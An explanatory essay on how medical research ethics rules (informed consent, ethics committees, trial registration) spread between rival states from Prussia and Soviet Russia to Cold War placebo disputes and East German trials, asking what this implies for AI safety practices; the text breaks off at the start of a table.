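# How biomedical research ethics spread across rival states and what that implies for AI

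## What are the rules of medical research, and how can rules spread between states?

Biomedical research ethics is the set of principles and rules that protect people in medical studies. Its best-known statement is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which doctors' organisations first adopted in 1964 and have revised many times. In practice, most of the protection comes from three kinds of rule. Researchers must obtain informed consent, which means that a person freely agrees to take part after learning the study's purpose and risks. A committee must approve the study before it starts. Medical journals also set conditions for publishing the results, the most important being that the researchers made their plan public beforehand.

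Rival states, meaning states that compete for power and distrust each other's political system, have adopted much the same rules for medical research. The United States and the Soviet bloc did so during the Cold War, and the United States and China have similar rules today. American and Chinese companies now compete over artificial intelligence amid a similar rivalry. If rules for experiments on people could spread between rival states, perhaps rules for AI safety can too.

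### One trial, from protocol to journal

Suppose a hospital team wants to test a new tablet for high blood pressure. It first writes a protocol, a plan that sets out which patients may join, how many are needed, who gets the new tablet and who gets an existing drug, and which measurement the team will use to judge whether the tablet works.

The protocol then goes to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The committee can approve the study, approve it with conditions or turn it down. American regulations require at least five members of varying backgrounds (eCFR). In a routine trial like this one, committees concentrate on risks and benefits to individuals, fair selection of participants and informed consent (Rothstein, Zimmerer et al., *International scope of biomedical research ethics review*, 2024). The committee might ask why the protocol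 excludes patients over 70, or send back a consent form that mentions the side effects only on its last page.

The team next registers the trial by entering its plan in a public register before it enrols anyone. The pressure to do this comes largely from journal editors. In *Clinical Trials*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals consider a trial for publication only if the team registered it by the time the first patient consented. Approval by an ethics committee does not replace registration. The entry must contain 24 standard items and be free for anyone to read.

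The editors worry mainly about selective reporting. If the tablet fails to lower blood pressure but the patients happen to sleep better, the team may be tempted to write the trial up as a sleep study, or not publish it at all. A dated entry lets any reader check what the team set out to measure. The ICMJE points out that registering a trial only when the manuscript is ready serves none of the purposes of registration.

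A doctor sits down with the first patient only at this point, and explains what the study is for, what could go wrong, and that the patient may refuse or leave later. While the trial runs, the team follows good clinical practice (GCP), the detailed standard for running and recording drug trials that regulators require before they accept the data. The latest version is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns countries' technical requirements for medicines.

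When the team then submits its article, the journal asks for the registration number and a statement on whether the team will share its patients' data with names removed. Editors can refuse the paper, which is a serious penalty for a researcher whose career depends on publishing, but they cannot fine anyone or close a laboratory.

### How far the rules have spread

The *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* (2024), from the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), is the broadest inventory of these rules. It lists over 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines in more than 130 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Cuba and Iran.

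The count is nearly useless as a measure of protection. OHRP lists mandatory rules and voluntary guidelines together, because the terms mean different things in different countries, and it warns that entries may be incomplete or out of date. It also leaves out state and provincial rules. More basically, one country can have a dozen guidelines and no working committee, while another protects its patients with a single law that inspectors enforce.

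In a comparison by Rothstein and colleagues, specialists in research ethics and law from 22 countries reported whether ethics committees in their countries may consider a study's effects on society, such as its consequences for public health or for fair access to treatment. Eight countries, including China, Canada and the United Kingdom, require committees to consider these effects. Another thirteen permit it, though ten of these do so only by not banning it. Only the United States tells its committees not to consider such effects, so that speculation about the distant future does not block useful research.

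China and the United States therefore both have ethics committees, but a Chinese committee must ask a question that an American one is not allowed to ask. The difference would matter a good deal if medical review were used as a model for AI, since many of the worries about AI concern people who never agreed to take part. It is harder to tell how much the difference matters in medicine because, as Rothstein and colleagues admit, nobody in most of the countries generally knows how often or how rigorously committees consider effects on society, or whether their reviews have changed any research.

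### How a rule gets from one state to another

Two states can arrive at the same rule without any contact, for example if each has its own scandal and chooses the same remedy. Political scientists use the word "diffusion" only when one government's choice depends on what other governments chose earlier, as Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define it in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy. Gilardi (2012) insists in *Transnational diffusion* that diffusion is the process and not the result. The existence of ethics committees around the world therefore does not by itself prove that any state copied another.

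Simmons and colleagues sort the possible causes into coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion means that a stronger state, or an organisation under its influence, changes a weaker state's incentives to adopt a rule. Force is the extreme form, but a milder one, conditional access, is more important for medicine. Outsiders may enter a market, receive a grant or publish in a journal only if they follow the rule. *The Ethical Regulation of Social Research from a Global Perspective* (Marzano, 2018) reports, citing the research ethics scholar Mark Israel, that American research grants oblige recipients of any nationality to apply American ethical standards. To prove coercion, one has to identify the power behind the rule and show that it wanted the rule and how it influenced the adopters, for instance through their dependence on its money. Rivals usually try hard not to depend on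 each other, so coercion seems to have little scope between them unless one side controls something that the other badly wants.

Rules can spread through competition between equals, in which a government changes a rule, perhaps reluctantly, because a competitor's version is drawing away investment or export orders. The clearest case among the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce is treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one once their main competitors had. In medicine, a country that hopes to host drug companies' trials might shorten its ethics review because its neighbour has just done so. So competition can weaken a protection as well as spread it. It may also invite ethics dumping, the practice of moving research to a country with weaker oversight because the home country would not allow it.

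Learning is a change of belief based on evidence. Rothstein and colleagues compared 22 countries partly to encourage it, hoping that knowledge of foreign practice would suggest improvements at home. The usual formal model is Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with a rough probability that a policy works and revises it as results come in from abroad. Suppose a health ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that public registers reduce the hiding of failed trials. A neighbour with a register then reports an improvement that is three times as likely if registers work as it would be if they did not. The ministry's odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises its probability to 75%.

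Real governments learn less carefully than this. Gathering all the evidence is expensive, so they look at a few conspicuous successes and can learn the wrong lesson. Lee and Strang found that rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Research ethics is even harder to learn about, because its rules succeed by preventing injuries, and prevented injuries can't be observed.

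Emulation means copying a rule because respected peers have it, whether or not anyone knows it works. In psychology, a field close to medicine, the Italian Association of Psychology's research code directly copies the philosophy of its British and American counterparts, according to Marzano. For rival states, emulation is perhaps the most interesting of the four because it can cross ideological lines. The sociologist John Meyer and colleagues showed that between 1950 and 1970 all countries expanded mass schooling, whatever their ideology, political system or level of development. The drawback is that states also adopt norms as symbols, before they have the means to put them into practice.

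Rules also need people to spread them. Doctors, scientists and officials who trained together and trust the same kinds of evidence form professional networks. Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community when it influences policy. Some of the Italian committee members Marzano interviewed had learned how committees work during many years of study in Britain, the United States or Canada.

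Networks also make the four causes hard to tell apart. When a young doctor comes home from a famous foreign hospital and sets up a committee like the one she saw there, she may have learned that committees protect patients, or she may be copying an institution she admires. If a foreign grant paid for the committee and came with conditions, some coercion was involved too. Simmons and colleagues concede that it is difficult to draw sharp lines between the causes. Gilardi would prefer to leave coercion out of diffusion, because conditions imposed from above differ from influence among equals. He covers it anyway because so much of the literature does.

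### Rules that change only paper

A state or university can adopt a rule without changing its practice, which sociologists call decoupling. Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, studied countries that had ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights. Ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Poorer countries had signed without the resources to follow through, but they did not necessarily sign in bad faith.

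Marzano describes an Italian psychologist, whom he calls Alberto, who sent a paper to an international journal. The journal asked for proof that his university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university had no such committee. His head of department, who had never seen the study, agreed to certify that it complied with the university's code of ethics, which covered the conduct of professors and students and had nothing to do with research. Since approval has to come before a study, they backdated the certificate and sent it on headed paper.

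This is one anonymous case from social science, and the man telling it thinks the requirement is idiotic. He suspects that such cases are not very rare but has no systematic data. His account of the hospital committees that review Italian drug trials relies on two long-serving members, who said that medical staff control the committees and mostly approve what other doctors submit. That evidence is also thin, but it is more worrying if true, because drug trials can injure people.

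A rule can also fail when everyone obeys it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, distinguishes the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where people carry out a policy but it doesn't achieve what they wanted. A case from Brazil, which Marzano cites from Israel's work, fits the second kind. A committee told a researcher to collect signed consent forms, written in the indigenous language Xavante, from individual participants. Xavante has no standard written form, many of its speakers are bilingual, and the community makes its decisions together at daily meetings. The researcher could have complied fully and left the participants no better informed. An inspector would find this kind of failure harder to detect than a faked certificate, because every form would be in order.

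### Imposed, or spread without a plan?

Scholars disagree about what drove the spread. The historian Zachary Schrag calls the extension of medical-style review to the social sciences "ethical imperialism", with medicine imposing its rules on other fields. Israel, who compared Brazil and South Africa, describes the relation between rich and poor countries similarly. In his account, people travel in both directions, but money, values and procedures move only from rich countries to poor ones, and researchers who do not comply may lose funding, publications or their jobs.

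Marzano objects that imperialism covers only what somebody intended. He also objects to the opposite view, that a practice spreads by contact like an infection, because more contact between people can just as easily produce conflict. He calls this view "diffusion", but Simmons and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include coercion, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. He prefers isomorphism, a term from the study of organisations for the pressures that make institutions grow alike. The pressure can come from an authority, from uncertainty that leads weaker organisations to imitate successful ones, or from the shared training of a profession.

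Italy fits this mixed account fairly well. Foreign journals demanded certificates and the psychologists copied a code, but when Marzano wrote, the Italian ministry had issued no directive making research funds depend on ethics approval. Outside pressure had weaker effects in Italy than in Brazil or South Africa. Marzano attributes this to the strength of Italian science, its limited need for money from heavily regulated countries and, above all, the Italian state's inaction.

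Ethics review for social science came slowly and unevenly to Denmark, Finland and France, and neither the state nor the professional associations led the change. Scattered groups of researchers sought out, created and extended review procedures so that they could continue their work. This looks like the reverse of imperialism, although the researchers may have first needed review because of a foreign journal or funder, in which case foreign pressure prompted their initiative. The European cases also all concern countries on good terms with the United States, where nobody had a political reason to refuse an American practice, so they do not show what happens when a rule comes from an adversary.

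### The AI practices in question

The AI rules that might spread between states in a similar way apply to frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. It can publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It can report incidents to a regulator or the public when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it. It can also maintain human oversight, meaning that a person with the authority to stop the system can see what it is doing.

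AI safety practices correspond only loosely to the rules of medical research. A safety framework is somewhat like a registered protocol, because both record a commitment before the results are in, and outsiders can later hold the developer or research team to it. Informed consent has no obvious counterpart in AI, because a doctor can talk to each participant in a trial, but there is no list of the people a released model might harm.

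## Did rival states start from the same rules?

Rival states started from largely the same rules. Before any international code existed, a monarchy, a parliamentary republic and a communist dictatorship had each told doctors to obtain a patient's consent before experimenting. Prussia, the largest state in the German Empire, did so in 1900, followed by the Weimar Republic, which replaced the Empire, in 1931 and Soviet Russia in 1936. The three texts look very similar, although they did not cover the same kinds of experiment.

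### Prussia, Germany and Soviet Russia

Each text came after doctors had harmed people. In the 1890s Albert Neisser, who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, was looking for a serum treatment for syphilis at his university clinic in Breslau. He injected syphilis serum into eight healthy people, and four later developed syphilis. Neisser maintained that the prostitutes among them had caught it through sex. *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (Moll and Krischel, 2023) quotes an assistant who said the clinic left alone anyone who refused, but would never have reached its goal if it had told people the whole truth. A disciplinary court fined Neisser 300 marks, and a few years later he became a full professor. The Prussian directive that followed came from a press campaign and criticism in the Prussian parliament, not from the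 medical profession.

The German guidelines of 1931 followed a disaster in Lübeck, where 251 newborns swallowed a tuberculosis vaccine that a laboratory had contaminated with live tuberculosis bacteria, and 72 died. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the vaccine's developer, Albert Calmette, had convinced a court that it was routine treatment and no longer an experiment, so nobody had to tell the parents about the risks. Julius Moses, a physician who criticized what he called "experimental mania", drafted the guidelines, and the interior ministry issued them after debate in parliament and the press.

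Soviet Russia's rules responded to problems in private practice. The lecturer I. Ya. Bychkov later explained, in 1939, that several doctors had injured patients with untried methods, and that investigators had no official rules to judge them by. He added that rules would also protect inventors from unfair complaints. The health commissariat's scientific council therefore set up a commission, and approved the commission's regulation on 23 April 1936. *Background of biomedical research in Russia (XX century)*, in the Russian journal Качественная клиническая практика (Good Clinical Practice), prints the main clauses. *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931) gives the full German text in English.

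| | Prussia, 1900 | Germany, 1931 | Soviet Russia, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Procedures that do not serve diagnosis, healing or immunisation | New treatments and pure experiments | New treatments that may endanger patients |
| Consent | Clear consent after an explanation of possible harm; no minors or legally incapable adults | Clear consent after an explanation, from the person or a legal representative; an emergency exception for treatment only | Consent of the patient or a legal representative |
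| Animal tests first | No rule | Yes, where possible | Yes, where necessary and possible |
| Records | Entry on the patient's chart | Report on purpose, reasons, method and consent | Detailed entry in the case history; heads of institutions report results |
| Who is responsible | Head of the institution, or a doctor with the head's special permission | Physician in charge, including for doctors acting on his instructions | Medical head of the institution |
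| Independent committee | None | None | None |

The row on consent makes the rules look more uniform than they were. The Prussian directive covered only procedures that offered the patient no benefit, so it didn't apply to a doctor who tried a dangerous new cure. The Soviet regulation allowed tests that aimed to relieve the patient's condition but made no provision for experiments on healthy volunteers. Only the German guidelines of 1931 covered both new treatments and experiments that offered the subject no benefit.

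The guidelines were also the most demanding of the three. They ruled out exploiting a patient's poverty, experimenting on the dying, and conducting any experiment that endangered a child. Moll and Krischel think they paid more attention to social conditions than later international codes did. Their weak point was that they required "appropriate" instruction before consent, which left the doctor to decide what was appropriate.

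The Soviet commission could have copied the German text, which was by then five years old, but the reasons Bychkov gave were all domestic. If each government was reacting to injuries in its own country, this was not diffusion as political scientists use the term. The three texts are therefore poor evidence that rules spread between rivals, but better evidence that very different governments adopt similar remedies when doctors hurt patients and the public or the courts notice.

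The three also shared a weakness, since none required anyone outside the institution to review a study before it began. According to the Russian journal, ethical questions in the Soviet Union stayed with the health bureaucracy. Prussia left them to the head of the hospital. Neisser headed his clinic, so the directive that his case provoked would have left him to authorise his own experiments.

### The Nuremberg Code

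The first international landmark came out of the Doctors' Trial, which began in Nuremberg in December 1946. An American military tribunal tried 23 Germans, 20 of them physicians, for experiments that had tortured and killed concentration camp prisoners. All the judges were American, whereas the main Nuremberg trial had also had Soviet, British and French judges. In 1949 the Soviet Union held a comparable trial in Khabarovsk of Japanese servicemen accused of preparing and using biological weapons.

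Several defendants argued that American scientists had done much the same before the war and that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and the prosecution's first expert on medical ethics, condemned the camp experiments. But when defence lawyers asked him about American malaria experiments on prisoners, he condemned those too, because prisoners could not be true volunteers. His answer made the prosecution's position harder, since it now had to define what made a risky experiment permissible, as Shuster (1997) explains in *Fifty Years Later*.

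The prosecution turned to Andrew Ivy, a physiologist whom the American Medical Association had nominated. Ivy presented three principles, beginning with consent, and testified that they reflected common practice. Under cross-examination he admitted that the association had adopted them that December, expressly for the trial, and said that no written principles had existed anywhere before. But Germany had guidelines from 1931, and Ivy himself told the court about them twice. Both times the prosecutor let the subject drop. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated secret American experiments, describes the exchange in *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* and considers the German guidelines more comprehensive than the code that the trial produced.

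That code had several authors. Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist working for the prosecution, listed six conditions for legitimate research in an April 1947 memorandum. The judges adopted much of his and Ivy's language, expanded the list to ten points and put it in their August 1947 verdict. They also added the subject's right to end the experiment, which neither doctor had proposed.

Scholars disagree about the origins of the Nuremberg Code. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial. A reappraisal* (1996) derives it mainly from legal concepts, on the grounds that medical codes of the time did not address consent. *The Nuremberg Code–A critique* traces it to the German guidelines of 1931. Both could be right, since a ministry rather than a medical association issued those guidelines.

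The first principle begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent and be free from force, fraud and pressure. He must also know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and method, the inconveniences and dangers he can reasonably expect, and the possible effects on his health. Whoever starts, directs or carries out the experiment has a personal duty to make sure the consent meets these conditions, and can't escape that duty by delegating it.

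Many doctors thought the Nuremberg Code did not apply to them. As the psychiatrist Jay Katz later summed up their attitude, it was a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary physicians. The judges had not intended that limit. According to MIT Technology Review, medical scientists found the Code poorly conceived and unrealistic, and for decades it influenced policy and practice only sporadically.

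Their indifference was partly self-serving, but the trial had also left a gap. The victims were prisoners who never thought they were being treated, so the court did not have to decide what a doctor owes a sick patient when he tries something new that he hopes will help. American doctors in the 1940s relied on patients' trust and did not usually ask for consent even to ordinary treatment. ACHRE notes that the American Medical Association's judicial council did not endorse informed consent in treatment until 1981. Taken literally, the requirement of legal capacity would also have ended research on infants and many psychiatric patients.

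According to Shuster, no country has adopted the whole Code as law, and no major medical association has adopted it as its code of ethics. The US Department of Defense did adopt the Code's principles in 1953.

### Doctors write their own rules

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, after years of committee work. Annas (2024) writes in *The Nuremberg Code isn't just for prosecuting Nazis* that physicians wanted their own text because judges had written the Nuremberg Code and because doctors did not want to be associated with the defendants at Nuremberg. Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, had a more practical objection to the Code. He called it a "rigid set of legalistic demands" and thought the Declaration would be more widely useful.

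The Code sets out the subject's rights, while the Declaration sets out the doctor's duties, and they differ most clearly on consent. The Declaration kept the old German distinction between research that may help the patient and research that serves only science. For the first kind, it allowed exceptions to informed consent, for instance when the doctor believed that silence was in the patient's best medical interest. For example, a doctor in 1965 might have wanted to try a new drug on a woman who did not know that she had cancer. The Code required him to tell her the purpose of the experiment, but the Declaration let him withhold it if he believed that learning of her cancer would harm her.

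Critics have accused the World Medical Association of trying to undermine Nuremberg. The charge gained credibility in 1992, when the association elected Hans-Joachim Sewering, a former SS member, as its president. He withdrew after public protest. But his election is weak evidence of the association's motives in 1964, and doctors who wanted to study sick children or test drugs on their own patients had reason enough to want a more flexible text. Shuster, who reports the accusation, also finds that every version of the Declaration implicitly accepts Nuremberg's authority.

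The *Declaration of Helsinki* added committee review at its first revision, in 1975. Researchers everywhere were to send their protocol to an independent committee "for consideration, comment and guidance". The earlier texts of 1900, 1931, 1936, 1947 and 1964 had all left the judgement to the researcher or his superior, but the change was modest because the committee could not stop a study. The United States had required committee review since 1953, but only for research inside the National Institutes of Health's own facilities in Bethesda, according to EUPATI's *Historical Overview*.

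Committee review can also weaken consent, because a doctor whose colleagues have already judged a study acceptable may feel less need to ask for the patient's consent. Shuster sees this tendency in the Declaration's rules for research combined with treatment, where peer review was meant to supplement consent but sometimes replaced it.

### Consent becomes treaty law

Unlike doctors' associations, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, can bind governments. The UN Commission on Human Rights began drafting it in the late 1940s, and the General Assembly adopted it in 1966 with no votes against. Article 7 bans torture and also bans subjecting anyone "without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". Shuster sees this as the Code's basic requirement restated as international law.

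The Soviet Union signed the covenant in 1968 and ratified it in 1973. The United States signed in 1977 but ratified only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Both Cold War blocs thus accepted the principle, but the covenant never bound the two superpowers at the same time. China signed in 1998 and has not ratified.

States probably agreed more easily because the clause is so short. It does not mention animal tests, records or committees, and it does not specify how much a person must know before consent counts as free. A government could accept it without changing anything in its hospitals, and refusing it would have meant defending experiments on unwilling people only twenty years after the Nazi camps.

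### How scandal produced American law

Binding rules in the United States came from injuries at home. Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962 after thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects. Grand Valley State University's *Significant Events* lists several such pairs of scandal and law. In 1966, Beecher's "Ethics and Clinical Research" described unethical experiments that researchers at renowned universities had reported in leading journals. These researchers were the ordinary physicians who supposedly needed no code. The press meanwhile debated other cases, including one in which researchers injected cancer cells into elderly patients.

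The Tuskegee study caused the greatest outrage. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in poor, badly educated Black men in Macon County, Alabama. It offered them free medical examinations but did not tell them they had syphilis. Penicillin was an established cure by the 1950s, but the researchers withheld it. When other doctors diagnosed syphilis in some of the men, the researchers intervened to prevent treatment, according to the research office at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. Many of the men died of the disease. The government ended the study only after newspapers exposed it in 1972, 25 years after American judges had declared consent absolutely essential.

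The government appointed a panel to investigate. A subcommittee of Katz, Brown and colleagues concluded that the protection of research subjects was a current and widespread problem, and pointed to the hearings and bills already under way in Congress. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission on research ethics and required institutions applying for federal research grants to have a review board. That same year the health department turned its 1971 guidelines into federal regulations.

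The commission met monthly for almost four years and produced the Belmont Report, which bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The report is better known, but the law's condition on grants probably did more to change daily routine, because universities that had been free to ignore the Nuremberg Code could not ignore a rule on which their research budgets depended. Because the law worked through grants, it gave the government much less control over privately funded research.

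### Were common principles enough?

The record suggests that the rules were not obeyed, though some of the failures are weaker evidence of this than others. Moll and Krischel count two early cases as failures of the Prussian directive. Paul Ehrlich had his syphilis drug arsphenamine tried on several hundred patients without their consent, and in 1912 Friedrich Franz Friedmann had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians. But Ehrlich was trying to cure and Friedmann to immunise, and the directive exempted both purposes, so these cases show that the rule was badly drafted more than that it was disobeyed.

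The German guidelines of 1931 formally remained in force until 1945, throughout the experiments in the concentration camps. This is the most notorious failure of such rules but perhaps the least informative, because the state wanted the experiments, and a ministry's circular can't restrain a government that controls the ministry, the courts and the police.

The Tuskegee study is harder to reconcile with the belief that principles prevent abuse. The United States had a free press and independent courts, and American judges had written the Nuremberg Code. US health officials still continued the study for another 25 years. No outside reviewer had the power to stop them, and they did not risk losing money or their positions by continuing.

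In the Soviet Union, the doctors' rules were also part of a doctrine that put the collective before the individual. According to the Russian philosopher Boris Yudin (1995) in *Medical Ethics, History of Europe*, the oath that new doctors had to swear from 1971 emphasized their responsibility to the people and the Soviet government more than their duty to the patient. Under Stalin and later, researchers carried out fatal experiments on soldiers and prisoners, and the public learned of them only after censorship eased in the 1980s. So although Soviet regulations treated patients' consent the same way German and American ones did, they protected patients much less if an official wanted an experiment to go ahead.

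The historian of bioethics Jonathan Moreno writes that research practice eventually became more alike, in the 1960s and 1970s in the West and after the Cold War in the East (*Bioethics Was Forged in Horror. It Can Be Lost the Same Way*, The MIT Press Reader). By his dating, common practice came decades after the first common principles.

The principles were still useful in the meantime, because they gave later reformers a text they could adopt without conceding anything to a rival. *The significance of the Nuremberg Trials of 1945 for developing biomedical ethics* (Khokhlov, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), written at a time of open hostility between Moscow and Washington, presents Russia's present-day ethics committees as a direct result of Nuremberg and treats a code by American judges as a common inheritance. But the principles also had to reach the people who run the experiments. As late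 as 1994, according to Yudin, most Russian researchers did not know the international norms, although Moscow had ratified the covenant 21 years earlier and Soviet Russia had required patients' consent since 1936.

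## How did communist states test drugs on people?

The Soviet Union tested new drugs in hospitals that a committee in Moscow selected, and for decades it condemned the West's standard type of trial as unethical. East Germany, its ally, ran hundreds of trials to Western protocols because it needed the drug companies' money. East and West disagreed about how to find out whether a drug works and whether a doctor may give a sick person a placebo to do so. Consent was hardly in dispute, since Soviet Russia had required it from 1936 and East German law required it too.

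### The committee in Moscow

In September 1921, Soviet health officials required the company Glavanil to hand over the results of clinical trials of a syphilis drug before any clinic could use the drug. A 1926 decree required clinical testing for the approval of all new drugs, twelve years before the United States passed its main drug law. The government also wanted to stop depending on medicines from the "bourgeois West".

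After several reorganisations in the 1930s, the Pharmacological Committee decided on applications for Soviet and foreign drugs, usually meeting every two weeks or every month. It could refuse an application or order clinical trials. It could also register a drug on the existing evidence, but rarely did.

If an institute applied with a new heart drug and the committee wanted a trial, the committee chose the hospitals based on its view of their expertise. Most were in Moscow and Leningrad. *Clinical Trials of Rhodiola rosea in Tomsk in the Late Soviet Period* (Vasilyev, Zvonareva and Petrenko, 2020) describes an exception, in which a stimulant plant from folk medicine was tested in the Siberian city of Tomsk. The chosen clinics had wide freedom to design and run the trial. They reported to the committee, which interpreted the results and recommended for or against registration. Its decision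 applied to the whole Soviet Union, except between 1958 and 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev let the fifteen republics decide for themselves.

The committee kept the clinics' reports confidential, and access to them is still restricted. Doctors published some results in journals, but readers could not tell which results were missing. The committee's members were at first eminent physicians from a Moscow research university, and more and more ministry officials joined them after 1970. Their power to choose which clinics ran trials created a risk of favouritism, because a clinic that hoped for the next trial had a reason not to disappoint them. Soviet officials presented the central choice of hospitals as a sign of coherent policy and paid little attention to this risk.

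### Why Moscow rejected placebos

In a standard Western trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo (a pill with no active ingredient). This prevents doctors from giving the new drug to the healthier patients. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, so doctors can't see an improvement just because they hope the drug works.

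Soviet regulators considered the West's four trial phases wasteful and too remote from ordinary practice. They also publicly rejected randomisation, double blinding and placebos as exploitation of trial participants, because a patient on a placebo might go without a medicine that works. They argued that Western companies tested drugs for profit, even if that meant denying some patients treatment, whereas a socialist industry had no such motive and its drugs were therefore safer to begin with. Before 1970, most Soviet trials only observed patients who took the drug.

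The political argument was weak, because good motives don't show whether a drug works. If 70 of 100 patients recover on a new drug, it has helped only if fewer than 70 would have recovered without it, and a trial without a comparison group can't show that. The objection to placebos was more serious, and non-communists raised it too. The American paediatrician Earl Brewer (2007) recalls in *A peripatetic pediatrician's journey into pediatric rheumatology* that a founding member of his research group objected when it planned to test slow-acting arthritis drugs against a placebo in children. The dispute spread to Norway, where a senior member of the government held hearings on the ethics of the plan. Neither drug proved very effective, and the children on placebo were the safest because they avoided the side effects.

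Soviet regulators made exceptions to the rule. They accepted placebos in vaccine trials, since healthy people lose no treatment by taking one, and also in some trials of plant medicines, oral contraceptives and drugs for irregular heartbeat. They probably exempted the heart drugs because leading investigators admired Western methods. If so, a sufficiently respected specialist could get around the official ethics.

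### Western methods in Soviet clinics

In the early 1980s, some Soviet institutes took up randomised controlled trials against official policy and called them "modern" or "progressive". There is no evidence that anyone punished the institutes. These words suggest the institutes were emulating others, although they may also have become convinced that the method gave better answers.

Brewer's memoir describes in unusual detail how such trials got past the authorities. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on scientific cooperation, which came to cover childhood arthritis. The Soviet partner was the Institute of Rheumatology, led by Valentina Nassonova. The institute belonged to the Academy of Medical Sciences, which reported to the Supreme Soviet rather than the health ministry, so Nassonova could argue that the Pharmacological Committee had no say in her agreement with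 the Americans.

The committee disagreed and impounded the drugs for the first placebo trial when they arrived at the Moscow airport. Brewer watched Nassonova confront the customs director and get them released. For the second trial, a ministry official took the drugs to his own office and released them on the condition that nobody publish the data until the American manufacturer paid a registration fee. The committee approved the third trial in January 1989, after American officials and scientists answered its questions about the drug. The first two trials together enrolled 393 Soviet and American children.

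In Brewer's account, the officials fought over control and money, and the ethics of placebos hardly came up. The ministry wanted to sell drug trials to foreign companies at about a third of the American price, but it had no buyers because it lacked credibility. Nassonova settled one argument by saying that a Soviet official could not ethically accept money for research that helped children. Brewer took part in the dispute himself and never met his main opponent, Vladimir Lepakhin of the Pharmacological Committee. Even so, if ministry officials had thought placebo trials exploited children, they would presumably have said so while they had the drugs locked up.

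### Russia adopts the Western model

By the end of the 1980s Lepakhin himself was discussing a reform based on American, British and French practice. A new state centre for evaluating medicines opened in 1990, and Russia then made the randomised trial its standard and dropped the Soviet system completely. The collapse of communism removed the political case against Western methods. The wish to sell trials probably helped too. Brewer had noticed it years earlier, and American rules on foreign trial data gave Russian hospitals a reason to meet Western standards.

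Russia's ethics committees emerged after the Soviet system ended. *Compliance mechanisms available in Russia to ensure adherence to ethical guidelines* (Kubar, 2016) reports that a 1993 law gave them legal status and made written consent compulsory. Since 2010, an ethics council at the health ministry has had to review every planned drug trial, while a separate state centre judges the science. A hospital also needs its own committee to be accredited as a trial site, but that committee mainly monitors trials the state has already approved. A central body therefore still makes the main decision, as it did in Soviet times. Trials are no longer secret, at least formally, because the authorities now publish lists of trials, ethics decisions and inspection results.

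Inspections give some idea of how well the rules work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first inspected a Russian trial centre in 1995 and had made 99 inspections by July 2014. It found nothing objectionable in 65, faults that it left the investigators to correct in 33, and grounds for official action in one. Russia's own inspectorate, founded in 2004, found mistakes in 49% of its routine inspections, typically in consent forms and patient records. A quarter of the cases involved the local ethics committee. The inspectorate announces routine visits a year in advance, so it probably sees hospitals in better order than usual.

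Other evidence suggests that practice lagged behind the law. *Unapproved clinical trials in Russia* (2021) examines studies in light of the requirement for ministry approval. In *When the standards aren't standard*, Geltzer (2009) interviewed Russian doctors, medical students and patients about evidence-based medicine, which means choosing treatments based on the results of clinical trials. She found that working conditions made it very hard to follow, and that parts of the profession used the term strategically.

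### East Germany's trials for Western companies

East Germany comes closest to a natural experiment on whether research rules work under a hostile political system, because Western companies tested the same drugs under the same protocols on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

In the 1960s, East German doctors began testing Western drugs, sometimes without telling the manufacturer, to help the country decide which to buy or copy. In 1983 the state came close to insolvency and ordered every part of the economy to earn Western currency. *The role of the State Security Service (Stasi)* (Erices, Frewer and Gumz, 2018) describes how the health ministry sold blood, treated foreign patients, trained foreign doctors and offered its hospitals for drug trials. *Patients in GDR trials were not properly informed* (The Hospitalist) reports that the health service earned about 16.5 million West German marks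 from the trials between 1983 and 1990. This was too little to rescue the economy, from which the government had wanted an extra 300 to 400 million marks in 1983 alone.

An advisory office at the health ministry coordinated the trials. KoKo, a foreign trade ministry department that worked closely with the secret police (the Stasi), negotiated the contracts and was entitled to half of the revenue. The trial protocols required each study to follow the Declaration of Helsinki and East German law. The contracts set the procedure in advance and protected the companies even if patients were harmed.

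The public learned little about this at the time. In 2013 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Western companies had used more than 50,000 East Germans as test subjects, many without their knowledge. Two teams of historians have since searched the archives. *Testing ground GDR* (Erices, Frewer and Gumz, 2015) presents the first team's results. The medical historian Volker Hess led the second team at Berlin's Charité hospital, and Charité's *Öffentliche Präsentation des Abschlussberichts des Forschungsprojekts* (2016) summarises its findings.

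| | Erices and colleagues | Hess's team (Charité) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1983–1990 | 1961–1990 |
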